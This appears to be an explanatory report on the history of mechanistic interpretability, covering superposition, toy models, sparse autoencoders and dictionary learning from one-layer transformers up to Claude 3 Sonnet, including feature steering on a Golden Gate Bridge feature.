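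One author checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. He sorted around a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm, particularly among weak activations. This is what the two-tier theory predicts, though the check was informal, unblinded and limited to one neuron.

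After publication the team also lost confidence in its measure. In a later note on the paper, it reported that a neuron can have a single meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly, and that strong activations are a poor guide to weak ones once researchers optimise for clean strong activations. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore good evidence that the strongest activations became easier to label, but little evidence about whether each neuron had a single meaning, which was the original aim.

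The failure provided some evidence for superposition. Performance dropped when SoLU made it harder to spread features over neurons, and recovered when LayerNorm made it possible again. Elhage and colleagues called this the first real, if circumstantial, evidence for the hypothesis over its rivals. But they had added LayerNorm because it helps with the scale of activations and with training in general, and those effects could also explain the recovery.

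### A network with known features

Superposition was hard to test directly because nobody had a list of the features in a language model. In September 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues got around this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by inventing features and training tiny networks to store them. They had no settled definition of a feature, but their working definition was a property that a large enough network would dedicate a neuron to. Unlike the definition the team inherited from the work on image models, this one doesn't require that a person can name the property.

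The input is a list x of n numbers, each of which is a feature by construction. Feature i is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

- compression: h = Wx
- recovery: x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable constants, or biases. Column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction that the network assigns to feature i. The loss is the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

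L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In a first experiment, a network had to represent 20 features of decreasing importance in five dimensions. Without a ReLU, it always kept only the five most important features. With a ReLU, it still did this when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, the network stored more than five, at first by placing pairs of less important features in exactly opposite directions. The researchers saw the same pattern with 80 features in 20 dimensions.

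The ReLU matters because it can delete interference. Suppose that only feature j is active. The network's output for some other feature i, which should be zero, is then

ReLU((Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

If the two directions point away from each other, the dot product is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, which is the correct output. If the dot product is slightly positive, a small negative bias can cancel it. A linear network has no ReLU, so interference of either sign adds error, and storing more features than dimensions is never worthwhile. With the ReLU, the serious errors occur when several features are active at once, which becomes rare as sparsity increases.

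### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and one number to store them in. The researchers also worked out the theoretical losses for this case, but the arithmetic here is original to this report. Each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S, and when active, its value is uniform on [0, 1].

The network can store both features in opposite directions by setting W = [1, −1] and b = 0. It then stores x₁ − x₂ and returns ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are correct. If both are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two uniform values averages 1/6, the error occurs in both outputs, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3.

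With W = [1, 0] and the second feature's bias set to its mean, p/2, the model stores the first feature and guesses the second. It recovers the first feature perfectly, so the expected loss is the variance of the second. That is its mean square, p/3, minus the square of its mean, p²/4, or p/3 − p²/4.

Sharing is better when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7.

| Probability that a feature is active | Loss from sharing | Loss from storing one |
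|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |

When each feature is active one time in a hundred, sharing produces about a hundredth as much error as dropping one of them. The advantage also depends on importance. If the second feature has importance I, no greater than 1, the threshold by the same calculation is p = 4I/(2 + 5I). A feature a tenth as important as the first is worth storing only if p is below 0.16.

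These two solutions have equal losses at the threshold, but crossing it abruptly changes which one is better. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. They trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, and the results fell into the regions their theory predicted, where the second feature was either absent, stored in the opposite direction to the first, or given the dimension to itself.

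The real boundary is less neat than 4/7, because a trained network can choose weights between these fixed options. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case exactly, without biases, and found that the best weights sometimes shift gradually. He also found another solution at low sparsity, in which both features point the same way with weights of about 0.7, so the network stores their blend. With a bias, this blend has an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4 for equally important features, the same as storing one and guessing the other, so the comparison with sharing is unaffected.

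### Pentagons, tetrahedra and correlated features

With many features, their directions formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and defined the share of a dimension that feature i receives as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature perpendicular to all the others scores 1. Each member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = ½. Three features at the corners of an equilateral triangle have dot products of −½ with each other, so each scores 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. The trained networks clustered at such fractions, including ¾ for a tetrahedron and ⅖ for a pentagon. As sparsity changed, features moved from one arrangement to another instead of spreading out smoothly.

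The researchers thought the geometry looked "too elegant to be true" and suspected that some of it was peculiar to their setup. Two of them, Henighan and Olah, later reported that the shapes were cleaner when more features had to fit in the same space and when training lasted longer.

Correlation matters more for real networks, where features certainly don't occur independently. In the toy networks, features that tend to occur together ended up perpendicular if there was room. With less room they lay side by side, and with still less the network stored only their average. Features that never occur together tended to interfere, often by pointing in opposite directions. If correlations determine which features share a neuron, two models trained on similar data could have the same mixtures. Someone comparing the models to detect polysemantic neurons could then mistake the mixtures for real units.

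All of this work assumed unlimited training data. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (January 2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the same kind of network on limited datasets. When data was scarce, the networks overfitted by storing individual training examples in superposition, but with more data they stored features. Someone who decomposes an overfitted network might therefore mistake memorised examples for general concepts. Small synthetic models remained one of the team's regular tools.

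### Computing with overlapping features

MLP layers transform information as well as store it, so Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. This normally takes two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so a network with 100 features and 40 neurons would have room for only 20 of them. When features were dense, each neuron handled a single feature, but when they were sparse, neurons handled several, and the network approximated the absolute value of more features than it had neurons.

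In one mechanism they found, two features share a neuron but interfere with each other unequally. Suppose the neuron receives the first feature with weight 2 and the second with weight ½, and sends its result to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. Each feature reaches its own output at the right strength, since 2 × ½ = 1 and ½ × 2 = 1. But the first feature leaks into the second's output with weight 2 × 2 = 4, while the second leaks into the first's with weight only ½ × ½ = ¼. A second neuron suppresses the large leak by pushing the second feature's output below zero, and the final ReLU then sets that output to zero.

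Many neurons in these networks gave a large weight to one feature and small weights to one or more others. Their strongest activations would come almost entirely from the main feature, and their weak ones from a mixture. Researchers had seen this pattern in language models, and such neurons would pass the SoLU test despite having several meanings.

### How far the toy results reach

The results on storage have unusually good independent support. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere used their own code to reproduce various core experiments from a draft of the paper. Redwood's Kshitij Sachan added that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions, so the thresholds are not universal.

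Neel Nanda, by then an independent researcher, tested the assumption that features are directions. Martin Wattenberg and colleagues had trained a transformer on Othello moves. They could recover the state of the board from its activations with a small nonlinear network, but not with a linear one, which counted against the assumption. Olah suggested that the model might be using different features. Nanda found that the model represented each square as "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of black or white, and that these features were linear. When he edited them, the model produced legal moves for the edited board. He wrote in a comment on *Toy Models of Superposition* that the assumption could really have failed.

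Neither result shows superposition in a language model. The replication confirms only what happens in a toy model, and the Othello result is about directions but doesn't establish how many a layer holds. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition and the mix of clean and polysemantic neurons would probably carry over to real networks, but were much less sure about the geometry. The team was choosing its methods based on a hypothesis it had demonstrated only in toy models. In the May 2023 *Circuits Updates*, Trenton Bricken and others still described their next investigation as a way either to find superposition in real models or to become significantly less confident in their way of decoding it.

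### Three ways to deal with superposition

Elhage and colleagues hoped that researchers could one day list every feature in a model and use the list to make claims about safety. For example, researchers might show that features for deceptive behaviour play no part in certain circuits. Showing that a model has no "deception" feature at all would not be a realistic goal, since an accurate representation of the world has to include deception. Ruling features out of a circuit requires a complete list of them, and because of superposition, a list of neurons is not enough. They proposed three ways to get a complete list.

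One approach was to train models without superposition, which was easy in the toy networks. Adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute activations (an L1 penalty) removed superposition but raised the loss. In a language model the increase looked much greater, because many features are extremely rare. For example, language models have information about several of the researchers themselves, although their names presumably account for far fewer than one token in a million. Giving every such feature a neuron would take an enormous layer.

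"Toy Models of Superposition" suggested that mixture-of-experts models might avoid superposition. These models divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks for each token, so they can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. Superposition is useful because a feature is active much less often than a neuron could be, and mixture-of-experts models take advantage of the same difference. If a model used computation only for the neurons that fired, splitting a polysemantic neuron into separate ones would require no extra computation.

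After training, researchers can leave the model as it is and search its activations for an overcomplete basis, a set of more directions than the activations have dimensions. In this method, called dictionary learning, they collect activations in a matrix H and look for matrices A and B such that H ≈ AB, where each row of B is a feature direction and A is mostly zeros. Dictionary learning cannot harm the model's performance, but researchers have to recover many features from fewer activation values, without knowing in advance how many features there are.

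Elhage and colleagues used a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to put an upper limit on how many features a model could store in superposition. If a fraction p of n features is active at a time, reliable recovery from m dimensions requires m to be at least some constant times n · p · log(1/p). For a fixed p, the number of recoverable features therefore grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, which helps anyone trying to list them. But the limit rises quickly as features become sparser, and reducing p from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 raises it almost sevenfold.

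Researchers could also combine the two approaches by training a model with less superposition and then decoding what remains. A small reduction in superposition should barely affect the loss, because training pushes the amount of superposition to a point where small changes in either direction make little difference.

An early comment on the paper favoured the first route. Adam Jermyn and Evan Hubinger, then outside researchers, worked with Nicholas Schiefer of Anthropic on toy models with many more neurons. They found a way to initialise and train the models that made them monosemantic, with one feature per neuron, and concluded that, at least in some limits, this might involve no trade-off.

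### Why the team gave up the first route

By May 2023 the team was concentrating on dictionary learning. That month's *Circuits Updates* gave the reason that ad hoc experiments had convinced the team there was no very easy solution. In October, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explained more fully that the team had expected models without superposition to perform worse, but had accepted this because such models would still be useful for research. After much work, the team had concluded that the approach was "more fundamentally non-viable".

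The researchers trained language models with increasingly sparse activations, up to one-hot activations, where only one neuron is active at a time. One-hot activations rule out superposition within the layer because no combination of neurons can encode a feature, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

Bricken and colleagues explained this using a model with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and that feature determines the next token. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the correct token.

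1. The neuron fires only for A. When it fires, the model predicts A's token with certainty, at no loss. In the other three quarters of cases the model has to divide its prediction equally among three tokens, at a loss of ln 3. The average is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
2. The neuron fires for A and for B. Whether or not it fires, the model has to divide its prediction between two tokens. The loss is always ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

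The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss. With no neuron, the loss would be ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A neuron that either fires or doesn't can reduce this by at most ln 2, and only if it fires half the time. A neuron reserved for one rare feature almost never fires, so it provides very little information. A neuron that fires for several rare features provides more information and reduces the loss further, even if the features have nothing in common.

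This is a valid counterexample to the idea that sparse activations are enough to produce neurons with one meaning each. It doesn't prove that every neuron in a sparse model will be polysemantic, because the result depends on how often each feature occurs. If A occurs half the time and the other three features a sixth of the time each, a neuron that fires for A alone gives a lower loss (0.55) than one that fires for A and B (0.61). The result also depends on having too few neurons. With three one-hot neurons, A, B and C could each have their own neuron, D could be represented by no neuron firing, and the loss would be zero. The argument therefore needs the additional assumption that neurons are scarce, which is reasonable because real language models probably have far more features than neurons.

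Bricken and colleagues pointed out that the choice of loss also matters. Under squared error, the two cases in their example have the same loss. If the model outputs a probability for each of the four tokens, the loss is ¾ × ⅔ = ½ in the first case and also ½ in the second. The toy networks of 2022 used squared error, so this problem did not show up in them. Language models are trained with cross-entropy, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not make them fully monosemantic.

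That conclusion is broader than a four-feature example can support, and it rests mainly on the trained models. In the January 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Brian Chen and Olah described two of the neurons behind it and wrote, more cautiously, that the team had "deprioritized" the approach. The first neuron, from a one-layer model with sparse activations, fired for "it" before "'s", "and" before a slash, and "many" or "some" before "of". No other neuron distinguished these cases, but the model still made sensible predictions for each because the residual stream also carried the current token. Chen and Olah described the neuron as being in superposition with the stream. The penalty had moved the overlap from the MLP layer to a place where it was harder to analyse.

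They then cut off this source of information by replacing the residual stream with the MLP layer's output, which severely damaged the model. One neuron now fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy". The model used the strength of the activation to tell them apart, predicting words such as "was" or "had" after a weak activation and "acy" after a strong one. The output layer can do this because each token's score is a different linear function of the neuron's activation. In Chen and Olah's example, a neuron with activation x gives three tokens the scores x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8. The first token has the highest score of the three when x = 1, the second when x = 2 and the third when x = 3.

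In this model, two unrelated meanings lay at different distances along the same direction, so a feature was no longer a direction. This was worse for the team than ordinary superposition, where it could at least search for directions. Dictionary learning did not change the language model's training. The team used a separate network for it, a sparse autoencoder, which learned to reconstruct activations with a squared-error loss. That loss does not create the same incentive to merge features.

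## 2023: sparse autoencoders on a one-layer model

Dictionary learning requires researchers to choose how many features to look for, and in spring 2023 the team had no principled way to choose. If they look for too few, one learned feature may combine several real ones, and if they look for too many, one real feature may be split among several learned ones. The team also still had no settled definition of a feature. In "Attacking Superposition with Dictionary Learning", a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Trenton Bricken and six colleagues wrote that sparse decompositions sometimes suggested simple hypotheses about a model, but they were not yet persuaded that the decompositions revealed the model's basic units and were not just a convenient way to view it.

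In a companion note, most of the same researchers tried to solve both problems by defining features as the simplest factorisation of the activations. In the factorisation A = SD, a larger dictionary of directions D takes more information to write down, but it allows sparser feature strengths S, which take less, so the total should be lowest when the dictionary is the right size. This worked on synthetic data made by projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions. When the researchers plotted reconstruction error against total information, the curve "bounced" at the true number of features. They thought a bounce in real activations would be significant evidence that real features existed.

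The team had first tried dictionary learning on small classifiers for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because it expected them to be easier than language models. Adam Jermyn, Adly Templeton and others described this attempt in the January 2024 *Circuits Updates*. The classifiers had one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons. Dictionary learning often found several features per digit, each for a slightly different way of drawing it, and a feature for 0 also raised the classifier's score for 0. However, these features might just have been clusters of similar images. The researchers had also hoped to find an "elbow", a dictionary size beyond which the reconstruction error stops falling quickly, but did not. To get a low error, they needed almost as many features as images, or had to let many features be active at once. The problem proved harder than expected, so they switched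 to language models.

### The outside work that came first

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company, had tested a very simple form of dictionary learning in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from known directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and trained a small network to reconstruct the activations, with a penalty that kept few of its units active. To their slight surprise, the network's weights came to match the known directions. This worked over almost a tenfold range of penalty strengths, and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary.

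Their results on a small six-layer language model were much less clear. Dictionaries of different sizes learned quite different features, and Sharkey later suspected that his team had trained them too briefly. Bricken and colleagues credited the Conjecture group with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several approaches. Trenton Bricken had commented on the Conjecture report and, according to *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023), also replicated its results on artificial data.

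### How a sparse autoencoder decomposes an activation

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input. Here the input x is the list of neuron values that the language model's MLP layer computes for one token. The autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a fixed bias, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation. The encoder computes each activation as

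fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

where wᵢ is a list of weights and cᵢ is another bias. Because of the ReLU, most features can be completely inactive on any one token. Training adjusts the weights, directions and biases to minimise the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the activation of each feature. All feature directions have length 1, since otherwise the penalty could be reduced by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

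Take an invented layer with two neurons and a dictionary of three features:

- b = (3, 3) and λ = 0.2
- d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8)
- each wᵢ equals dᵢ, and each cᵢ is −0.1

If the neurons output x = (1.8, 4.6), subtracting the bias leaves (−1.2, 1.6). The encoder then gives

- f₁ = ReLU(−1.2 − 0.1) = 0
- f₂ = ReLU(0.72 + 1.28 − 0.1) = 1.9
- f₃ = ReLU(0.72 − 1.28 − 0.1) = 0

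The reconstruction is (3, 3) + 1.9 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.86, 4.52), which is close to x and uses only one feature. Other activations would give different losses:

| Feature activations | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (3, 3) | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| (1.2, 3, 1) | (1.8, 4.6) | 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| (0, 2, 0) | (1.8, 4.6) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| (0, 1.9, 0) | (1.86, 4.52) | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

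With three directions in two dimensions, many combinations reconstruct x exactly, and the penalty gives the sparse one the lowest loss among them. The penalty also shrinks activations. For example, when an activation of 2 would be exactly right, 1.9 gives a lower loss. In a later comment on the Conjecture report, Sharkey wrote that the L1 penalty should make autoencoders systematically underestimate feature activations.

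During training, some features stop responding to any input. Bricken and colleagues looked for these dead features four times in the first 100,000 steps and reset each one to point towards an activation that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. They also let the encoder weights differ from the feature directions, unlike in the example above. When several features had similar directions, their encoder weights tilted away from each other, which helped the autoencoder tell them apart.

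### Why the team chose a weak method

Finding the sparsest combination of features for an activation is NP-hard, so no known efficient algorithm always solves it. Established dictionary-learning methods approximate the answer, typically by refining it step by step for each activation. A sparse autoencoder computes its approximation in one step, with a single matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic methods before settling on the sparse autoencoder, which is a weaker method.

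The team chose a sparse autoencoder partly because it can handle billions of activations. They believed they would need very large datasets to find the features of a model trained on varied text.

They also worried that a stronger algorithm could recover features that are mathematically present in the activations but that the language model cannot extract. An MLP layer performs much the same operations as the autoencoder, so the two should be about equally able to extract features from superposition. Tom Henighan and Olah had already leaned towards autoencoders in May for similar reasons, though the team found them more fragile and more sensitive to training settings.

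The argument is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses the features the autoencoder finds. The autoencoder trains only on activations, not on what later parts of the model do with them, so it could learn patterns in the text that the model ignores. Researchers can therefore check a feature independently by changing it and observing the model's output.

### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

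In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied this method to a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. They considered this transformer the simplest language model that they profoundly did not understand. Because the model has only one layer, each feature affects the logits almost linearly. The researchers could therefore multiply a feature's direction by the later weight matrices to find which tokens the feature makes more likely, as the team had done with attention heads in 2021.

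The researchers trained the transformer on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, and then trained autoencoders on about 8 billion of its activation vectors. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the researchers studied one with 4,096 most closely. They excluded 168 of its features because they never fired in a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 that fired less than once in a million tokens and behaved atypically.

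One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active, so "Arabic script" describes its strong activations much better than its weak ones. Even the most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is a small part of what activates it.

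When the researchers subtracted the feature from the MLP activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. They also gave the model the numbers from one to ten and held the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued the text. In such tests, the generated text matched the feature's label.

The team similarly analyzed features for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64, and acknowledged that it had picked features that were easy to test. A short program can check whether a string is in Arabic script, but not whether a passage is about fantasy games.

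Some features also activated each other indirectly, through the text the model generated. One responded to words in capitals and another to underscores, and each made the next token more likely to be one that activates the other. Together they could produce variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE.

### Are the other features interpretable?

To find out whether the hand-picked features were typical, Jermyn rated a random sample of features and neurons without being told which were which. The team had learned from its SoLU experiments that strong activations can make a neuron look cleaner than it is, so it divided each unit's activations into intervals from weak to strong, and Jermyn scored each interval separately. He scored them out of 14, based on his confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and whether it fitted both the text that activated the unit and the tokens the unit made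 more likely.

Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, a gap too large to dismiss as noise. But he was the only rater, and he was also an author of the paper and had designed the scale with one other person.

For a larger sample, the researchers had Claude write an explanation of each feature and then, in a separate conversation, predict the feature's activations on new text from the explanation alone. Claude's predictions were more accurate for features than for neurons. Claude also used the explanations to judge which tokens a feature or neuron would make more likely, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

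A control experiment showed how easily the activation test can give misleading results. The researchers shuffled the entries in each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed what the model had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. Its features had a higher median score on the automated activation test than the real model's features. Many of them each fired on one particular token, which is easy to describe and predict. The shuffled model's features did no better than chance on the test of output tokens, and Jermyn also rated the real model's features higher.

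*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that autoencoder quality metrics were broadly similar for random and trained transformers across model sizes and layers. A good label for what activates a feature may therefore describe the text more than anything the model has learned. The tests on the model's output are better evidence of what it has learned, because the autoencoder was not trained on that output.

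### How much of the layer the features cover

Bricken and colleagues also replaced the MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became. If L is the model's normal loss, L₀ its loss with the MLP activations set to zero, and Lᵣ its loss with the reconstruction, the share of the layer's contribution that the features recover is

(L₀ − Lᵣ) / (L₀ − L)

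This was 79% for the dictionary of 4,096 features and 94.5% for the one with 131,072.

The 79% figure counts every feature in full, whether or not anyone can explain it, so it doesn't show that the researchers understood 79% of the layer. Bricken and colleagues also called it an overestimate, because setting the MLP activations to zero may damage the model unusually badly, which would make the recovered share look high. In informal experiments, they reached similar percentages by training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP layer. They also expected a long tail of rare features, so each further gain would take more features than the last.

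A stricter test would replace each activation with a prediction from the feature's written explanation. The researchers estimated that doing this naively for 100,000 features would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single 4,096-token text.

The team had looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working, but found none satisfactory. The total-information measure from May did not generally match their judgement of how interpretable the features were, and a run with hundreds of features active at once could score better than a sparser one. So they read features by hand, checked how often each one fired, measured reconstruction error and tested on artificial data with known features. They described themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent. This was a serious limitation because the method had many settings, and the team chose them partly by what looked interpretable to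 them.

### Feature splitting

The dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, the dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

Of the three base64 features, one mostly fired on letters and another on digits. The digit feature made further digits less likely, which makes sense because the tokenizer would have joined two adjacent digits into one token. The third at first seemed to follow no rule, but the researchers then noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction they had not thought to look for.

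The team conjectured that the model has an idealised set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster. If so, choosing the right number of features matters less, because a smaller dictionary gives a coarser but still usable description. The clustering also changed the team's picture of superposition. In the toy models of 2022, features were mostly spread apart, which limited interference, but in the one-layer model features with similar effects on the output lay close together.

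Splitting could also be an artifact of the L1 penalty. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that mainly responded to "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. The model may instead represent "the" and "physics" separately and add their effects. But two perpendicular features with activation 1 incur a penalty of 2λ, while one feature pointing along their sum incurs only about 1.41λ, so an autoencoder could learn a combined feature even if the model keeps the two apart. Bricken and colleagues accepted this possibility but thought the model probably did use some combined features, because they allow sharper predictions than adding two general effects.

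The experiments didn't settle which explanation is right, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that there might be no correct number of features. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) later found cases of "over-splitting", in which a feature with only two states split into many smaller ones with no clear interpretation.

### Do the same features appear elsewhere?

If dictionary learning finds real units, it should find similar ones in similar models. The researchers trained a second transformer that differed from the first only in its random starting point, and compared when features fired in the two models across about 41 million tokens. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. The Arabic feature had a correlation of 0.91 with its closest match.

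This is good evidence that the features don't depend on one particular training run. But both models had the same architecture and training data, so the features could still mostly reflect the data. Bricken and colleagues called this the most minimal version of universality one could hope for. They also pointed to similar features in other studies, including the base64, hexadecimal and all-capitals neurons in the team's SoLU models, but they noticed these similarities informally.

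A separate group provided stronger support. A few weeks before the Anthropic paper, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reported similar results in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two public language models with several layers. They decomposed the residual stream instead of the MLP activations. In early layers, their features scored much better on automated interpretability than the stream's own axes, random directions or the output of two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank with depth and almost disappeared in the last layer.

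Cunningham and colleagues also ran a causal test on sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to …". They changed a name in a sentence, recorded the feature values, and copied some of them into a run on the original sentence. They needed fewer features than principal components, a standard alternative, to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the changed sentence.

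Cunningham and colleagues also found that their autoencoders left out information the model used. Replacing the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with their reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so this was a large drop in performance. On MLP layers, so many features died that sometimes fewer were left than there were neurons. Like Anthropic's team in its MNIST experiments, they found that the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy had no bend that would point to one correct dictionary.

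Robert Huben, a co-author of that paper, wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023) that both teams had followed Sharkey's group, and that their work was a form of replication. Neel Nanda then replicated the core results of *Towards Monosemanticity* on another one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable. But more than half of his features fired very rarely, and almost all of these had nearly the same encoder weights. He could not work out what their shared direction meant. These results make it unlikely that the interpretable features were specific to Anthropic's model or code, but they do not show whether the features are the units in which a model computes.

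It was also unclear whether the method would work on a model people use. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters for a single MLP layer of 10,000 neurons. Training it might cost more than training the language model. They remained optimistic, partly because they now saw much of the remaining work as a problem of engineering and scale, in which the large AI companies have a lot of experience. Anthropic's next major paper on the method, in May 2024, was about a production model, and Hoagy Cunningham was one of its authors.

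## 2024: dictionary learning on a production model

In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al.) reported that sparse autoencoders also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model. The team studied the version customers were using at the time but did not disclose how many parameters it had.

The team had decomposed the activations of MLP neurons in the one-layer transformer, but in Sonnet it decomposed the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so the autoencoder takes less compute to train. The researchers also expected the middle of the model to contain interesting, abstract features. Finally, they suspected that large models spread single features over several MLP layers, which they called cross-layer superposition. The residual stream sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so an autoencoder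 trained on it receives the pieces of such a feature already added together.

The autoencoder was much like the one from 2023, with a change to the sparsity penalty:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

Because the penalty now applied to activation times length, the feature directions dᵢ no longer had to have length 1.

### Choosing the size of the dictionary

Large runs take a lot of compute, so the researchers wanted to predict good settings from small runs. They fixed λ at 5 and used the training loss as a proxy for quality, because dictionaries with a low loss at that setting tended to have interpretable features and fewer dead ones. The compute a run needs is roughly proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so doubling the number of features with the same compute means training for about half as many steps.

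The researchers tried many combinations of feature count and training steps, and recorded the lowest loss for each amount of compute. This loss fell approximately as a power law. The best numbers of features and steps also grew as power laws, with the number of features growing somewhat faster. The researchers used these trends to choose how long to train the largest dictionary, and extrapolated a similar trend to set learning rates. Anthropic said in its announcement that this was the same philosophy it used to predict the performance of large language models from small ones.

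These scaling laws show how to reach a low loss cheaply, but not whether a low loss is the right goal. Templeton and colleagues had little confidence that their proxy was the best one. They trained three dictionaries (the last column is calculated from the other two):

| Dictionary | Features | Dead after training | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
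| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

The 34M dictionary has eight times as many features as the 4M one, but only about four times as many live ones. The researchers counted a feature as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Some dead features may just be rare, since a feature for something that comes up once in 100 million tokens would probably not fire in the sample.

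In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so its average squared error was at most 35% of what it would be if the autoencoder always output the mean activation.

It is hard to tell from the size of the error how much it affects the model's performance. Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting a state-of-the-art sparse autoencoder at one layer usually makes a language model about as good at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. He was writing about sparse autoencoders in general and did not measure Sonnet, but his estimate is a reason not to read 65% as "most of what the model does".

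### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One feature in the 34M dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge, and its weaker ones are also on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions. The researchers had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (the text has nothing to do with the bridge) to 3 (the label fits cleanly). Strong activations fitted the label well and weak ones less so, as with the Arabic feature in 2023.

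The feature is not specific to English. The researchers gave Sonnet the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek. In every example they showed, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It does more than detect particular words, because it also responds to photographs of the bridge, even though the researchers trained the autoencoder only on text.

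To test what the feature does to Sonnet's output, the researchers steered the model:

1. At each token, the autoencoder splits the activation x into its reconstruction x̂ and an error, x − x̂.
2. The researchers fix, or clamp, the activation of feature i at a chosen value c and recompute the reconstruction.
3. They add the error back, and the later layers run on the result.

If dᵢ has length 1, the later layers receive x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ. Everything else in the activation stays the same, including the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

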